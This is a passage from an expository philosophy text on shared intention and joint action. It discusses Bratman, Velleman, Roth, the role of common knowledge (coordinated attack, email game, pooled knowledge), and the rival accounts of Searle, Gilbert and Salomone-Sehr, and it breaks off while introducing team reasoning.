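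David Velleman raised a harder problem in 1997. He started from the idea that to intend something is to settle whether to do it. If Ann intends that she and Bill fly to Boston, her intention settles whether they will. That leaves nothing for Bill's intention to settle, so he can't rationally intend the same thing, and the pair of intentions Bratman requires would be impossible.

Roth (2014), in *Prediction, Authority, and Entitlement in Shared Activity*, separates a causal form of this worry from a normative one. The causal form is about whether Ann has the power to bring it about that Bill flies, and the normative form is about whether she has the authority to decide it for him. Roth thinks Velleman is mainly concerned with power.

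Saying that Ann intends only to do her part doesn't solve the problem. If her part is just to walk at a certain pace, she could intend that and also intend to trip Bill. If she must intend it as her part in a shared activity, the definition is circular again. Roth adds that she could hardly intend this unless she and Bill had somehow already settled that they would act together, which is what we wanted to explain.

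Velleman's own solution is to make the intentions conditional. One person says, "I'll go for a walk if you will," and the other answers, "Then I will." On his analysis, each remark expresses an intention to walk on condition that the other intends likewise. Each intention meets the other's condition, so together they settle whether the two will walk, which neither does alone.

Roth (2004), in *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments*, objects that intentions conditional on each other settle nothing. When Bob intends to walk if Sue does, and Sue intends to walk if Bob does, Bob's intention is in effect conditional on itself. Intending to go cycling if it is sunny settles what to do once the weather is known, but intending to go cycling tomorrow if one then intends to go cycling leaves everything open. Bob's and Sue's intentions likewise fit equally well with both of them walking and with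 neither walking. Roth also imagines two people who each intend to shoot the other if the other intends likewise. Nobody would conclude that they should now form the unconditional intention to shoot.

Roth argues that making Bob's intention depend on Sue's conditional intention, and not on her being committed to walk, only moves the problem, because Sue would first have to form a conditional intention that settles something. Each could instead intend to walk if the other has an intention "like this one". But as Velleman himself noticed, what counts as a like intention then depends on what the first person intends, which in turn depends on what counts as a like intention. Bratman's interlocking intentions avoid this circularity. In the 1993 version, each party's interlocking intention refers to the other's plain intention that they J, which has a definite content of its own.

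In his later paper, Roth considers moving the condition inside what each person intends, so that Sue intends that they-walk-if-Bob-intends-likewise. Sue then seems to have a real commitment, like someone who intends to go to the beach if it is sunny. But unlike the weather, Sue's condition is under her control. If Bob would give up his intention as soon as Sue gave up hers, she can release herself from the commitment at any time by giving up her intention. Roth compares her to someone who intends to give a friend $1,000 unless they themselves snap their fingers within the next minute.

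These arguments are strong against a pair of intentions that both remain conditional, but they do not show that "I will if you will" is a bad way to start a walk. "Then I will" naturally means that the second speaker has simply decided to go. Roth himself finds it more natural to say that a conditional intention becomes unconditional once its condition is met.

### Prediction and interdependence

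In Bratman's account, the intentions are unconditional. People often intend things that depend on factors outside their control, as long as they can reasonably predict those factors. If the forecast is good, someone can intend to work on a tan at the beach this afternoon. Similarly, if Ann can reasonably expect Bill to intend that they fly to Boston, she can intend it too.

Because of persistence interdependence, Ann can do more than predict that Bill will intend the trip. She can be confident that he will intend it partly because she does, and that they will go if they both intend it. So she can see her own intention as settling whether they go, and Bill can see his in the same way. On Bratman's view, the two intentions settle the question together and each person keeps control over their own, whereas Velleman assumed that if one person's intention settles a question, the other's cannot.

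Roth's objection to conditional intentions does not apply to this arrangement. Each intention depends on the other to persist, but neither is conditional in content. Ann simply intends that they fly. If she drops the intention on a whim, Bill's will probably lapse too, but she will still have violated the demand for stability, because her intention contained no condition that released her.

One of Roth's two doubts about relying on prediction is that it may be the wrong way to treat partners. Suppose Ann wants her friend Ben to join a protest march but expects that he would never get around to it. She suggests lunch near the route and a film two hours later, correctly predicting that he will join the march to fill the time. Ann has not lied to Ben or forced him, but her intention that they march does not look like a commitment to a shared activity. Roth admits that this will not persuade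 everyone. Our reaction could also be due to the fact that only Ann knows the plan, which Bratman's openness condition already rules out.

The other doubt is about Ann's reasoning. To rely on Bill's intention, Ann has to think that it will be effective. It will be effective only if she intends the trip too, so she has to predict her own intention. But once she has predicted that she will intend the trip, she has nothing left to decide. Roth allows that people can sometimes predict their own decisions, for example if they forget the prediction before deciding, but denies that they can use such a prediction in making the decision.

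Roth aims this argument at a simple strategy of prediction and says that Bratman's subtler version escapes it. The reason seems to be that Ann only needs to predict that if she intends the trip and tells Bill, he will intend it too. She can base this prediction on what she knows about Bill, without assuming what she herself will decide. Once she decides and tells him, Bill can respond to an intention that already exists.

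This answers the causal worry but not the normative one, since being able to predict that Bill will go along does not give Ann any authority over him. Roth proposes that people who act together can sometimes act directly on one another's intentions. If one decides that the other should go to the shop, the other can carry out that decision without making it again. Bratman's account keeps the idea that each person acts only on intentions they formed themselves, but Roth's gives it up. Bratman can reply that two people planning a trip don't need authority over each other, only good reason to expect each other to come.

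Suppose Ann and Bill must decide at the same moment, without speaking, whether to board a plane for a trip together. Ann's decision can't influence Bill's, so she can't expect him to intend the trip because she does. She has to judge whether he already intends it, which depends on what he expects of her, which in turn depends on what he thinks she expects of him. Unless habit or an earlier conversation gives them a starting point, Bratman's conditions describe a state that Ann and Bill could be in, but not how they could reason their way into it.

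## What common knowledge requires and whether acting together needs it

If Ann and Bill talk before they go to the airport, they no longer have to guess what each expects the other to expect. The usual explanation is that talking gives them common knowledge of their intentions, which Bratman made a condition of shared intention in 1993 and again in 2014. But common knowledge requires much more than everyone knowing the same thing, and it is hard to create.

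### Everyone knowing, and everyone knowing that everyone knows

The standard formal definitions come from Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, who were studying networks of computers. Let E p mean that everyone in a group knows p. Then E E p, or E²p, means that everyone knows that everyone knows p, and so on. A fact p is common knowledge, written C p, if every level holds:

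C p = E p and E²p and E³p, and so on without end.

Suppose two children, Alice and Bob, both have muddy foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Let p be the fact that at least one child is muddy. Both children know p, so E p is true. But Alice can't rule out that her own forehead is clean, in which case Bob would see no mud and wouldn't know p. So Alice doesn't know that Bob knows p, and E²p is false.

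Their father now says in front of both that at least one of them is muddy, and asks whether either can prove that they are muddy themselves. Both answer no at the same time. When he asks again, both say yes. Alice has worked out that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and said yes the first time, and Bob has reasoned the same way about her. The father told them only what they both already knew, but without his announcement they would have kept saying no forever. Telling each child privately, without the other noticing, would not have helped either.

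The children did not have to learn the levels one by one. The announcement put them in a situation in which everyone knows both that p is true and that they are in this situation. This gives a second definition:

C p = E(p and C p).

C p appears on both sides because the definition treats it as a solution to the equation X = E(p and X), just as a number can solve an equation in which the unknown appears twice. The definition is therefore not circular in the way that critics thought Bratman's was. The equation has several solutions, including a plain contradiction, and common knowledge is the one that all the others imply, which logicians call the greatest fixed point. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996) note in *Common knowledge revisited* that this solution is equivalent to the endless list.

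### The coordinated attack

Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will be defeated. They have no plan to attack unless a message gets through. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. On this night the messenger always gets through. Let p be the fact that General A wants to attack at dawn.

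| Message delivered | What this adds | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| A's proposal reaches B | B knows p | A does not know that B knows p |
| B's confirmation reaches A | A knows that B knows p | B does not know that A knows that B knows p |
| A's reply to the confirmation reaches B | B knows that A knows that B knows p | A does not know that B knows this |

Each delivered message adds one level of mutual knowledge, but the sender of the last message does not know whether it arrived. The generals can therefore reach any finite level, but never common knowledge.

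No number of messages can make an attack safe. Suppose a plan guaranteed that neither general would attack alone, and that it needed ten messages. The sender of the tenth would attack without knowing whether it had arrived. To keep the sender from attacking alone, the other general would have to attack even if it had not arrived, so the tenth message is unnecessary. The same argument removes the ninth, and so on down to zero, but with no messages the generals do not attack. Therefore, under any plan that guarantees that neither attacks alone, neither ever attacks.

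Halpern and Moses connect this to common knowledge. A general who attacks under such a plan can infer that the other is attacking too, so whenever both attack, both know it. Because this holds every time they attack, they also know that they both know it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses also prove that if messages can always get lost, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have done so without any messages.

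The generals cannot reach common knowledge because they lack evidence, not because the list of levels is endless or the thoughts are too complicated for them. Fagin and colleagues point out that if each agent can be in only finitely many states, common knowledge amounts to some finite level, and the generals still cannot reach it.

### Announcements and clocks

The father's announcement creates common knowledge because both children hear it at once and each can see that the other hears it. Nobody can know that something is common knowledge unless the others also know that it is, so everyone has to come to know this at the same time. People can do this by shaking hands, talking face to face or signing a contract together.

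Uncertain timing can prevent common knowledge even when the channel is reliable. Suppose messages always arrive, either immediately or exactly one second later. The sender has to wait a second to be sure that the receiver has the message. The receiver may have got it immediately, and so has to wait a second after getting it to be sure that the sender knows it arrived. Each further round of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" takes another second, so they never reach common knowledge. The result would be the same if the uncertainty were a nanosecond. But if both can see the same clock and the message includes the time it was sent, it becomes common knowledge one second after that time that the message was sent.

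By this standard people never gain common knowledge of anything new, since even the two children do not take in their father's words at exactly the same instant. Fagin and colleagues offer two solutions. One is to describe time less finely. If each child needs eight to ten milliseconds to process what the father says, they will still give the right answers as long as he waits for both before asking again, so we can treat them as hearing him simultaneously. The other is to accept looser coordination. If messages always arrive within an hour and the generals need only attack within an hour of each other, A can send the order and attack immediately, and B can attack when the order arrives.

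### When common knowledge is only slightly out of reach

Guaranteed coordination is a demanding standard, and people often act without it. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, therefore asked how players should choose when they have many but not all levels of knowledge. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, works through a numerical version of this problem.

Two players, Row and Column, each choose A or B. A player who chooses A always scores 0. A player who chooses B scores 1 if a coin has landed heads and the other player also chooses B, and otherwise loses 2. Only Row sees the coin. If it lands heads, Row's computer sends a message to Column's. The computers then automatically confirm each message they receive until one is lost, and each message has a one in ten chance of being lost. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer has sent.

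If Row's computer has sent none, the coin landed tails, and Row chooses A. If Column's has sent none, either the coin landed tails, which has a probability of 10/11, or Row's first message got lost. Even if Row were certain to choose B after sending that message, choosing B would give Column an average of

(10/11 × −2) + (1/11 × 1) = −19/11.

So Column chooses A. Now suppose Row's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either the message got lost, which has a probability of 10/19, or Column's reply did. If the message got lost, Column has sent nothing and will choose A. So B gives Row at best

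(10/19 × −2) + (9/19 × 1) = −11/19.

Row chooses A as well. The same calculation applies after any number of messages, because a player who gets no further reply must think it slightly more likely that their own last message got lost than that the reply did. After a hundred messages, both players know that the coin landed heads, and each knows that the other knows it, through many levels, but they still choose A. If it were common knowledge, they could reasonably both choose B.

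According to *Faulty Communication*, a study of variations on the game, the result still holds when the messages are timed more realistically, and it extends to larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once. But it depends on who learns what. In *Coordination in an Email Game without "Almost Common Knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can coordinate without common knowledge if messages fail rarely enough. Suppose that when the coin lands heads, the mediator writes to both players, and each message has an independent one in ten chance of getting lost. A player who receives a message, and expects the other to choose B on receiving theirs, has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 from B. One message to each player is therefore more useful than a hundred confirmations in Rubinstein's game, where the exchange always ends with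 a lost message that leaves both players in doubt.

In experiments on close relatives of the game, people often choose B after only a few messages, contrary to what the calculation predicts. Lederman thinks that this is reasonable and that the calculation tacitly assumes the players are commonly certain of each other's rationality. Without that assumption, B can be a rational choice. For example, suppose Column thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Row will choose B after a single message, even though this is against Row's interest, and that otherwise Row will choose B after two. Column's expected payoff from choosing B after sending one message is then 7/19. Players can also be rational, and believe each other to be rational, while doubting whether the other believes this about them.

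Lederman applies the same idea to the generals. After receiving a fourth message, one of them could admit that he lacks common knowledge but reason that any sensible person would attack after three, so the other general will attack and he should too. This shows that the generals can attack together without common knowledge, even if each attacks only when he believes the other will. It does not refute the theorem, which is about plans that guarantee a joint attack. Morris and Shin (1996) call common knowledge necessary for perfect coordination, but it is not necessary for all coordination.

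### Whether sharing an intention requires common knowledge

The argument for requiring common knowledge starts from planning. Ann can plan around Bill's intention only if she knows about it. Her intention depends on what she knows of his, his depends on what he knows of hers, and so on. Bratman adds that openness helps make the intentions depend on each other.

This is a good argument for a few levels but not all of them. Ann needs to know that Bill intends the trip. Since his intention will last only if hers does, she also has reason to care whether he knows about hers. But she can book a flight without any view about the tenth level. The generals needed every level because they insisted on a guarantee against acting alone, whereas Ann only risks wasting a ticket.

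Blomberg (2016) argues in *Common Knowledge and Reductionism about Shared Agency* that reductive accounts should drop the common knowledge condition, which their defenders have mostly taken for granted. Without common knowledge, people can still be jointly responsible for what they do and treat each other as partners, not just as tools. Blomberg considers three arguments for the condition and finds that two fail. The third is intuitively compelling but relies on premises that a reductionist cannot accept. Blomberg (2015) argues in *An Account of Boeschian Cooperative Behaviour* that either common knowledge is unnecessary or reductive accounts fail to capture intentional joint action.

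A reductionist can correctly answer that common knowledge consists entirely of what individuals know, so including it does not make the account circular, but that is not a reason to include it. One possible reason is that it rules out concealment, as when Ann gets Ben to join a march without telling him her plan. However, requiring only that Ben know the plan would also rule out this case. In other possible cases, people conceal only what they know about each other's knowledge, but it is much less clear that they would fail to act together.

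### Groups that cannot make announcements

Many groups that seem to share intentions cannot attain common knowledge. Roy and Schwenkenbecher (2019), in *Shared intentions, loose groups, and pooled knowledge*, describe "loose groups", which have no codified structure and whose members cannot communicate reliably or openly. Protest movements and the hacker collective Anonymous are examples.

In their main case, two people are painting a house but cannot communicate with each other. The forewoman, Claire, has told each separately that they are part of a team, that she has told the other painter the same, and that she will coordinate the work. She collects reports and gives instructions, and the house gets painted. Each painter knows that the other has heard about the team, but neither knows that the other knows this about them, so the team's existence is not common knowledge. Nevertheless, the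 three seem to share an intention to paint the house, and Claire's messages let it guide their planning. If shared intention required common knowledge, they could not have one. Bratman's account does not imply that they lack a shared intention, because it offers only sufficient conditions, but it cannot explain the case either.

Requiring no knowledge at all would cause a different problem. Suppose many people cut their carbon emissions in the hope of meeting a climate target together. They cannot coordinate, and each thinks it unlikely that enough others will join in, but enough do. Roy and Schwenkenbecher accept that these people might share an intention in a minimal sense, as Ludwig's account allows. But the intention does not help them plan or bargain with one another, as it could if they had coordinators like Claire. David Lewis's weaker notion of common knowledge does not distinguish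 this case from one with coordinators either. It requires only that everyone has reason to believe p, has reason to believe that everyone has reason to believe it, and so on.

Roy and Schwenkenbecher's proposal starts from distributed knowledge, which is whatever follows from the members' combined knowledge. If Aaron knows that a warming climate means more extreme weather, and Betty knows that the climate is warming, they have distributed knowledge that there will be more extreme weather, even if neither has drawn that conclusion. A fact is pooled knowledge if at least one member knows it and it would still be distributed knowledge if no single member knew it. Each member of the painting team knows their own intentions, and Claire knows everyone's, so the team has pooled knowledge of its members' intentions.

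Their version of Bratman's account replaces common knowledge with pooled knowledge and adds the condition that members in Claire's position are aware of this pooled knowledge. Claire also intends that the members paint the house through everyone's intentions and meshing sub-plans. This will not happen unless she coordinates the others, so she is required to pass on what she knows, by the same norm that requires Ann to help Bill with his luggage.

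The proposal shows that a shared intention can function without common knowledge across the whole group. In the painting case, Roy and Schwenkenbecher still suppose that Claire has common knowledge of her role with each painter separately, but they say something weaker may be enough in other groups. The case also goes beyond Bratman's official topic because a forewoman has authority over her painters, though a friend who only passed messages between them could presumably do the same job. Roy and Schwenkenbecher suggest that knowledge of one another's intentions helps shared intentions function but may not be part of what they are, which fits well with Ludwig's argument that only the intentions themselves are essential.

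Bratman has also relaxed his own condition. In Ludwig's list of the conditions from Bratman's 2014 book, the parties must have common knowledge of A to D. D is the common knowledge condition itself, so the requirement refers to itself, as the fixed-point definition does. In his 2022 lecture, Bratman requires only that the facts be accessible to each party. If this means only that each can find out about the other's intentions, people can meet the condition even when messages sometimes get lost. But if the fact that these intentions are accessible must also be accessible, and so on, the generals' problem returns, because the generals lacked the evidence as well as the knowledge.

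### Shared logs, broadcasts and common code

Software agents can share information in ways that generals cannot. Halpern and Moses show that if everything the agents know comes from a common memory that they all see, whatever one of them knows is common knowledge. But if agents consult a log at different times, an agent that reads an entry does not learn whether the others have read it. The others could add entries to confirm that they have, but they would not know whether those confirmations had been read. Halpern and Moses prove that common knowledge is just as unattainable when every message arrives but there is no limit on how long it takes.

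A broadcast that reaches every agent within a second produces a state weaker than common knowledge, in which everyone knows within a second both the message and that this state holds. This is enough for actions that may happen up to a second apart. If delivery is certain but could take any amount of time, the agents can be sure only that everyone will act eventually. For programs that work in numbered rounds, it is often enough that each agent knows the message by the end of its own round three, for example, even if the agents do not finish that round at exactly the same time.

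Designers can also give agents information before they start, much as all licensed drivers know what a red light means. Under Halpern and Moses's definition, anything true in every possible run of the system is common knowledge from the beginning. But under this definition, an agent knows whatever follows from its information, even if the agent never works it out or uses it.

Giving agents knowledge of how the others choose is useful. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) gives an example from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The first player sees that the second has a 1 and the third has a 2, which have to be played in that order. The first player tells the third about the 2. If the second player knows that the first would do this only when the second has a 1, the second can infer what the card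 is and play it. Two levels of knowledge are enough for the first player to rely on this, because the second needs to know the strategy and the first needs to know that the second knows it.

Agreement in a stricter sense needs every level of common knowledge. In Sierra Miranda and Studer's consensus problem, one agent starts with 0 and the other with 1, and this is common knowledge. They must settle on one of the two values, and this counts as agreement only if the outcome is common knowledge. The first agent's strategy is to choose the smaller value, but it does not announce its choice. Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that the outcome, 0, is common knowledge if and only if the first agent's strategy is. If the second agent does not know the strategy, it cannot rule out that the first chose 1. If the first does not know that the second knows the strategy, it cannot know that the second knows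 the outcome, and the same holds at every further level. The theorem covers only unannounced choices, so a public announcement could still make the outcome common knowledge.

Common code can therefore replace an announcement if the agents have common knowledge that they all run it and if the code and their common inputs determine what they do. Two copies of a language model may not meet the second condition, because they can have different instructions or generate text partly at random. Knowing that the other agent is a copy is then not enough to predict its choice with certainty.

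## Rival accounts of acting together

Bratman explains joint action in terms of ordinary individual intentions, connected in part by what people know about one another. Searle thinks ordinary intentions can't explain it. Margaret Gilbert bases joint action on a commitment people make together and what they then owe one another. Salomone-Sehr (2023), in *How to be minimalist about shared agency*, argues that people can act together without sharing any intention, as long as a common plan coordinates what they do.

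### Searle's we-intentions

Searle's *Collective Intentions and Actions* (1990) defends the claim that we-intentions are basic with a counterexample to an account that Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller published in 1988. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their account gives three conditions for intending to take part in a joint action: the person intends to do their part, believes that the conditions for success obtain, and believes that the members of the group mutually believe this.

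Searle imagines a business school's graduating class, who have all learned Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand, on which people benefit society by pursuing their own interests. Each graduate intends to do their part in helping humanity by pursuing selfish interests, and each has the required beliefs. The graduates seem to meet all three conditions, but they go their separate ways and do nothing together. If they had made a pact on their last day to help humanity by getting rich, they would arguably be acting together, even if each then did the same things they would have done without the pact.

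Searle argues that Tuomela and Miller's conditions leave out cooperation. Requiring each graduate to intend to do their part in a *shared* activity would add it but make the account circular. This is a good objection to Tuomela and Miller, but it does not refute every reductive account. Two graduates who plan to win the same customers do not intend their plans to mesh, so they do not meet Bratman's conditions.

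Ludwig uses an example to reconstruct Searle's account of what form we-intentions take if they are basic. Jones stirs a hollandaise sauce while Smith pours in the ingredients. Their individual intentions to stir and to pour are not enough, since Jones might just be taking advantage of Smith's pouring. If each had only a collective intention to mix the sauce, it would be unclear what gets Jones's arm moving. Nor does Jones intend to cause himself to have a further intention to stir, because he intends to make a sauce. Searle therefore settles on an intention to achieve something collective by means of something individual, in this case the mixing by means of the stirring. This intention is special because of its type rather than its content.

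Ludwig doubts that acting together involves a distinct type of intention. When a passer-by joins someone who is pushing a car, the first person acquires some new beliefs and accepts the help, but it is hard to believe that their intention turns into a different kind of state. On the other side, Petersson questions whether Searle's we-intentions have to differ fundamentally in kind from individual ones. If they don't, a theory like Searle's may be no less economical than Bratman's.

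Searle also holds that what a person intends can't depend on whether that person is right about the world. Someone who stops to help with a stalled car may have the intention "we are pushing the car" even though the other person is only stretching before a run. According to Searle, the helper could have the same intention while hallucinating, with nobody else there. Likewise, a person can intend to shake hands with someone who turns out not to exist. On this view, one person can have a we-intention alone, so having one is not the same as sharing an intention.

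Several matching we-intentions are not enough for people to act together intentionally either. In Ludwig's counterexample, three inmates of widely separated institutions for the criminally insane each dream that an angel orders them to cooperate in blowing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Each is assigned a different part of the bridge and believes there are partners whose identities must stay secret. By coincidence, they all escape, plant their explosives on the same day and set them off at about the same time. Each has the intention that Searle describes, and they destroy the bridge together in the weak sense, but they don't do it together intentionally.

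Bratman (2022), in *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together*, makes the related objection that Searle leaves out the practical relations between participants. A defender of Searle could require that the we-intentions not match by accident. But then the relation between the participants would explain much of what makes the action joint, and it would be less clear why the intentions also have to be of a special type.

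Because each we-intention belongs to one person, Searle's theory does not produce a group agent.

### Gilbert's joint commitment

In Gilbert's best-known example, Jack and Sue are out walking together and Jack goes so fast that Sue can't keep up. Sue is entitled to rebuke him. A passer-by might also find him inconsiderate, but doesn't have that entitlement. Gilbert infers that Jack has an obligation to Sue in particular to notice the problem and do something about it, and that Sue has the same obligation to him. Gilbert also thinks that Jack needs Sue's agreement to leave the walk, unless they agreed beforehand that either could stop at any time.

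Bratman's conditions don't imply any of this. Gilbert's *Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency*, a response to Bratman's lecture, raises a related worry about stability. People can cancel their personal intentions whenever they like, so either Bratman's account relies on a new kind of intention, or a shared intention can collapse as soon as one party changes their mind.

Gilbert explains the case with joint commitment. Jack and Sue each openly express a readiness to be committed, together with the other, to going for a walk. Once this is common knowledge between them, the commitment exists, and it requires them to act, as far as they can, as a single body with that intention would. Because they made the commitment together, they can only cancel it together, whereas Jack could cancel a personal decision to walk on his own. Gilbert says that Sue in a sense already owns Jack's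 keeping pace with her, so she can demand it or let him off.

Gilbert calls people who have made a joint commitment a "plural subject". The name suggests an agent in addition to those people, and in 2007 Ludwig listed Gilbert among the philosophers who accept plural agents. Smith (2015), in *Shared Agency on Gilbert and Deep Continuity*, quotes an older passage in which she calls plural subjects "unified, complex entities", but he endorses Bratman's reading, on which the term refers only to the committed people themselves. On that reading, they have to imitate a single agent as well as they can, without becoming one.

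Because the commitment does not consist of personal intentions, Gilbert thinks it can outlast them. Suppose two hikers have agreed to climb to the top of a hill, but on the way up each decides, without telling the other, to go only halfway. Gilbert thinks it is still true that they intend to go to the top. Bratman considers a similar pair, Marta and José, who agree to walk to the bank while each secretly intends not to go through with it. He points out that their actual intentions explain why the walk will break down, and that whatever their agreement created does not explain their behaviour as an intention would. He suggests that the everyday idea of acting together covers both what it is and what participants normally owe each other, and that Gilbert builds the second into the first.

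Bratman seems right that the agreement no longer guides the hikers as an intention would. But each would still be obliged to tell the other before turning back.

### Pillagers, singers and the obligation to take part

Bratman also argues that people can act together without owing each other anything. In one of his cases, a pillager and a lazy plunderer raid a village. The pillager isn't entitled to hold the plunderer to his share of the search for loot, because nobody can have an obligation to help loot a village. In another case, two people enjoy singing duets, but each openly reserves the right to stop. Bratman accepts that people who act together often have obligations to each other. He explains these obligations by a moral principle from T. M. Scanlon's work on promising, roughly that people should live up to expectations they have deliberately created in others.

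Gilbert replies that the obligations she has in mind are of a different kind. All things considered, the plunderer ought not to search for loot, but he still owes it to the pillager to do so. She thinks this holds even for people whose partners forced them to join. She suggests that the singers have made a side agreement to proceed as if they had no obligations.

Salomone-Sehr answers with the example of experimental dancers who value their artistic freedom and agree that nobody has to stay or follow the choreography. If they all turn up and dance it anyway, they have performed together, and something other than obligation must explain why the performance was joint. Gilbert could reply that the obligations exist and the dancers have merely agreed to ignore them, but an obligation that nobody may invoke is hard to distinguish from no obligation.

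The pillager's case also raises a difficulty about morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that explaining these obligations through ownership or promising may not make them as independent of morality as Gilbert needs. Many people would say, for example, that a promise to commit murder gives nobody a claim to have it kept. If the pillager's obligation is like a promise, the wickedness of the raid may cancel it.

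Gilbert's account faces a charge of circularity because exchanging expressions of readiness looks like something people do together. If it is, Jack and Sue would already need a joint commitment to make one. The obvious reply is that each expression can be an individual act. Jack says "Shall we?", and Sue hears him and says "Sure". They still need the idea of a joint commitment to know what they are expressing readiness for, but Gilbert takes that idea as basic, so she doesn't face the problem that Bratman would. It remains unclear why two expressions of readiness should amount to a commitment, since people can be ready to do something and say so without having undertaken to do it.

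Smith thinks that Gilbert's and Bratman's accounts are closer than they appear. Both require participants to persist through difficulties, be flexible about their roles and help one another. They differ mainly in how the shared state ends. Any party can end a shared intention of Bratman's kind by giving up their own intention, whereas a joint commitment of Gilbert's kind lasts until the parties fulfil it or agree to drop it.

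Smith compares a joint commitment to having promised. On this account, the commitment consists in something people did and have not since fulfilled or cancelled, not in anyone's present state of mind. That would explain how the hikers could still be committed after both had changed their minds. It also means the commitment can affect what they do only through their memories and beliefs about it.

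### Salomone-Sehr's common plans

Salomone-Sehr returns to Searle's ballet example but changes the dancers. An authoritarian choreographer has designed every move, and each dancer intends only to perform their own part. The dancers are all narcissists who would be delighted if the others failed to appear, so none of them intends that the company perform the piece. They still perform it together, although only the choreographer intends that they do.

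On Salomone-Sehr's analysis, people act together if and only if their activities conform to a common plan and the plan figures in an explanation of why they jointly conform to it. A plan here is not a state of mind but a description, which Salomone-Sehr models as

P = ⟨A, G, h⟩,

where A is a set of actions, G is a set of purposes and h represents how the actions depend on one another. In a ballet, for example, h might specify that one dancer's lift follows another's jump.

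The requirement that the plan explain *joint* conformity rules out coincidences. Suppose two people separately intend that they both jump at the same moment, and both happen to jump then. The plan explains each jump, but nothing explains why the jumps coincide. The bombers at the Golden Gate Bridge fail the test for the same reason. Heavy coffee drinkers whose combined demand strains the water supply where coffee is grown also fail it, since no plan coordinates their drinking.

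Acting on a shared intention is one way to meet the conditions. Another is for a planner to devise a plan, divide it into parts and assign them. Assembly-line workers may do their parts without caring whether the product gets finished. Participants may not even know that there is a plan. For example, some underground stations have footprint stickers on the floor that keep crowds moving smoothly, and a commuter may follow them just for fun. AI programs that carry out tasks from an orchestrating program might meet the conditions in the same way, if what they do counts as intentional activity.

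The plan also has to work in the way the planner meant it to. Suppose a mother plans for her son and younger daughter to share the housework by cleaning their rooms, and tells their father. Before she can tell the children, he orders the son to clean his room as punishment for something else, and the daughter copies her brother. The mother's plan has caused both children to do what it specifies, but they are not carrying it out. Salomone-Sehr excludes such cases by requiring that the plan specify how it will bring about its own fulfilment, and that it bring it about in that way.

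A plan can arise without a planner. Passengers leaving a packed New York subway car bump into the person in front if they go too fast, and get their heels stepped on if they go too slowly. After some trial and error they all move at the same speed, and anyone who changes speed risks a collision. Salomone-Sehr counts this speed as a simple plan that nobody designed, and compares the process to natural selection. Patterns can also spread from one encounter to another. A greeting ritual may catch on because it is pleasant or easy to remember, and people may then keep to it because others disapprove of those who don't. Two colleagues who greet each other in a lift would be acting together in this sense even if they shared no intention.

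None of this requires a group agent. Salomone-Sehr sees no point in attributing the choreographer's intention to the company as a whole, and the subway passengers' plan may not be in anyone's mind.

### Whether this makes acting together too easy

The subway case looks much like the cases philosophers use as examples of people not acting together. Gilbert's strangers on a crowded pavement also adjust to one another until they can all keep moving. Salomone-Sehr can reply that these strangers are avoiding collisions together, even though they are not going for a walk together. By the same reasoning, Searle's picnickers might avoid collisions together while running to the shelter separately. This reply preserves the original contrasts, but it implies that people act jointly wherever they settle into a stable pattern.

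Salomone-Sehr argues that the passengers' individual plans can't explain why they keep to one particular speed, because many speeds would have let them leave without a collision. But the speed of the people immediately in front and behind explains each passenger's speed more simply. Calling the overall pattern a plan describes the result but adds nothing to that explanation. Greetings are a better case, because the ritual existed before the two colleagues met and both had learned it. The choreographer is a stronger case still, having worked out how the parts fit together and arranged for people to perform them.

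Even when there is a planner, the analysis counts some odd cases as acting together. Salomone-Sehr imagines a dancer so vain that the choreographer hides the rest of the company from her, so she believes she is dancing a solo. The analysis implies that she is performing with the others. Salomone-Sehr admits that such cases are marginal, and adds that anyone who wants to reserve the term "shared agency" for acting on shared intentions is disagreeing only about words.

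### What remains in dispute

Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022), in *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly*, ask how anyone could tell whether two of these accounts are competing or describing different things. They suggest separating the question of what distinguishes acting jointly from acting in parallel from the question of which states cause people's actions when they act jointly. Their answer to the first question is that joint actions have a collective goal, an outcome to which the actions are directed together and not just individually. Intentions might direct the actions to that outcome, but so might habits or features of the situation. Accounts that seemed incompatible may therefore describe different ways of meeting the same condition.

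This removes some of the conflict. The members of one company could have we-intentions, be jointly committed to the performance and follow a choreographer's plan, all at once. Searle still disagrees with Bratman about psychology, namely whether people who cooperate have a type of intention that people acting alone never have. Gilbert disagrees with Bratman about norms. She thinks that when people openly express their readiness to one another, they take on non-moral obligations that none of them can cancel alone. Salomone-Sehr disagrees with all three about explanation, and holds that what coordinates a joint action may lie entirely outside the participants' thoughts about one another.

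The difference matters if a dancer walks out on the day of the premiere. On Searle's view, the dancers who stay can still have we-intentions, and each of them could have one even if nobody else turned up. On Gilbert's view, the dancer who left still owes the others a performance unless they agree to release her. On Salomone-Sehr's view, the rest are still dancing together as long as the choreographer's plan explains how their movements fit together.

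## Team reasoning and the group as the unit of choice

When Ann and Bill had to decide at the same moment whether to board a plane, each had to guess what the other expected. Gilbert's joint commitment can't help them, because they can't speak to each other, and Searle doesn't explain how people come to have we-intentions. Some economists and philosophers think Ann and Bill are asking the wrong question. As long as Ann asks "What should I do?", she has to keep guessing. In team reasoning, she asks "What should we do?" and then does her part of the answer. The most developed versions of this theory come from the economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden.

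### A game that ought to be easy

The friends and the stranger on Fifth Avenue were in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none of them could have done better by changing only their own choice.

Blomberg (2021), in *Intentional cooperation and acting as part of a single body*, retells an example of Sugden's about two footballers. One passes the ball to the left or the right, the other runs left or right to receive it, and they have no time to communicate. A pass to the left would be better, but either is better than a pass that nobody receives. With simple numbers for how much each player wants each outcome (the passer's first), the game looks like this:

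| | Receiver runs left | Receiver runs right |
|---|---|---|
| Passer kicks left | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Passer kicks right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

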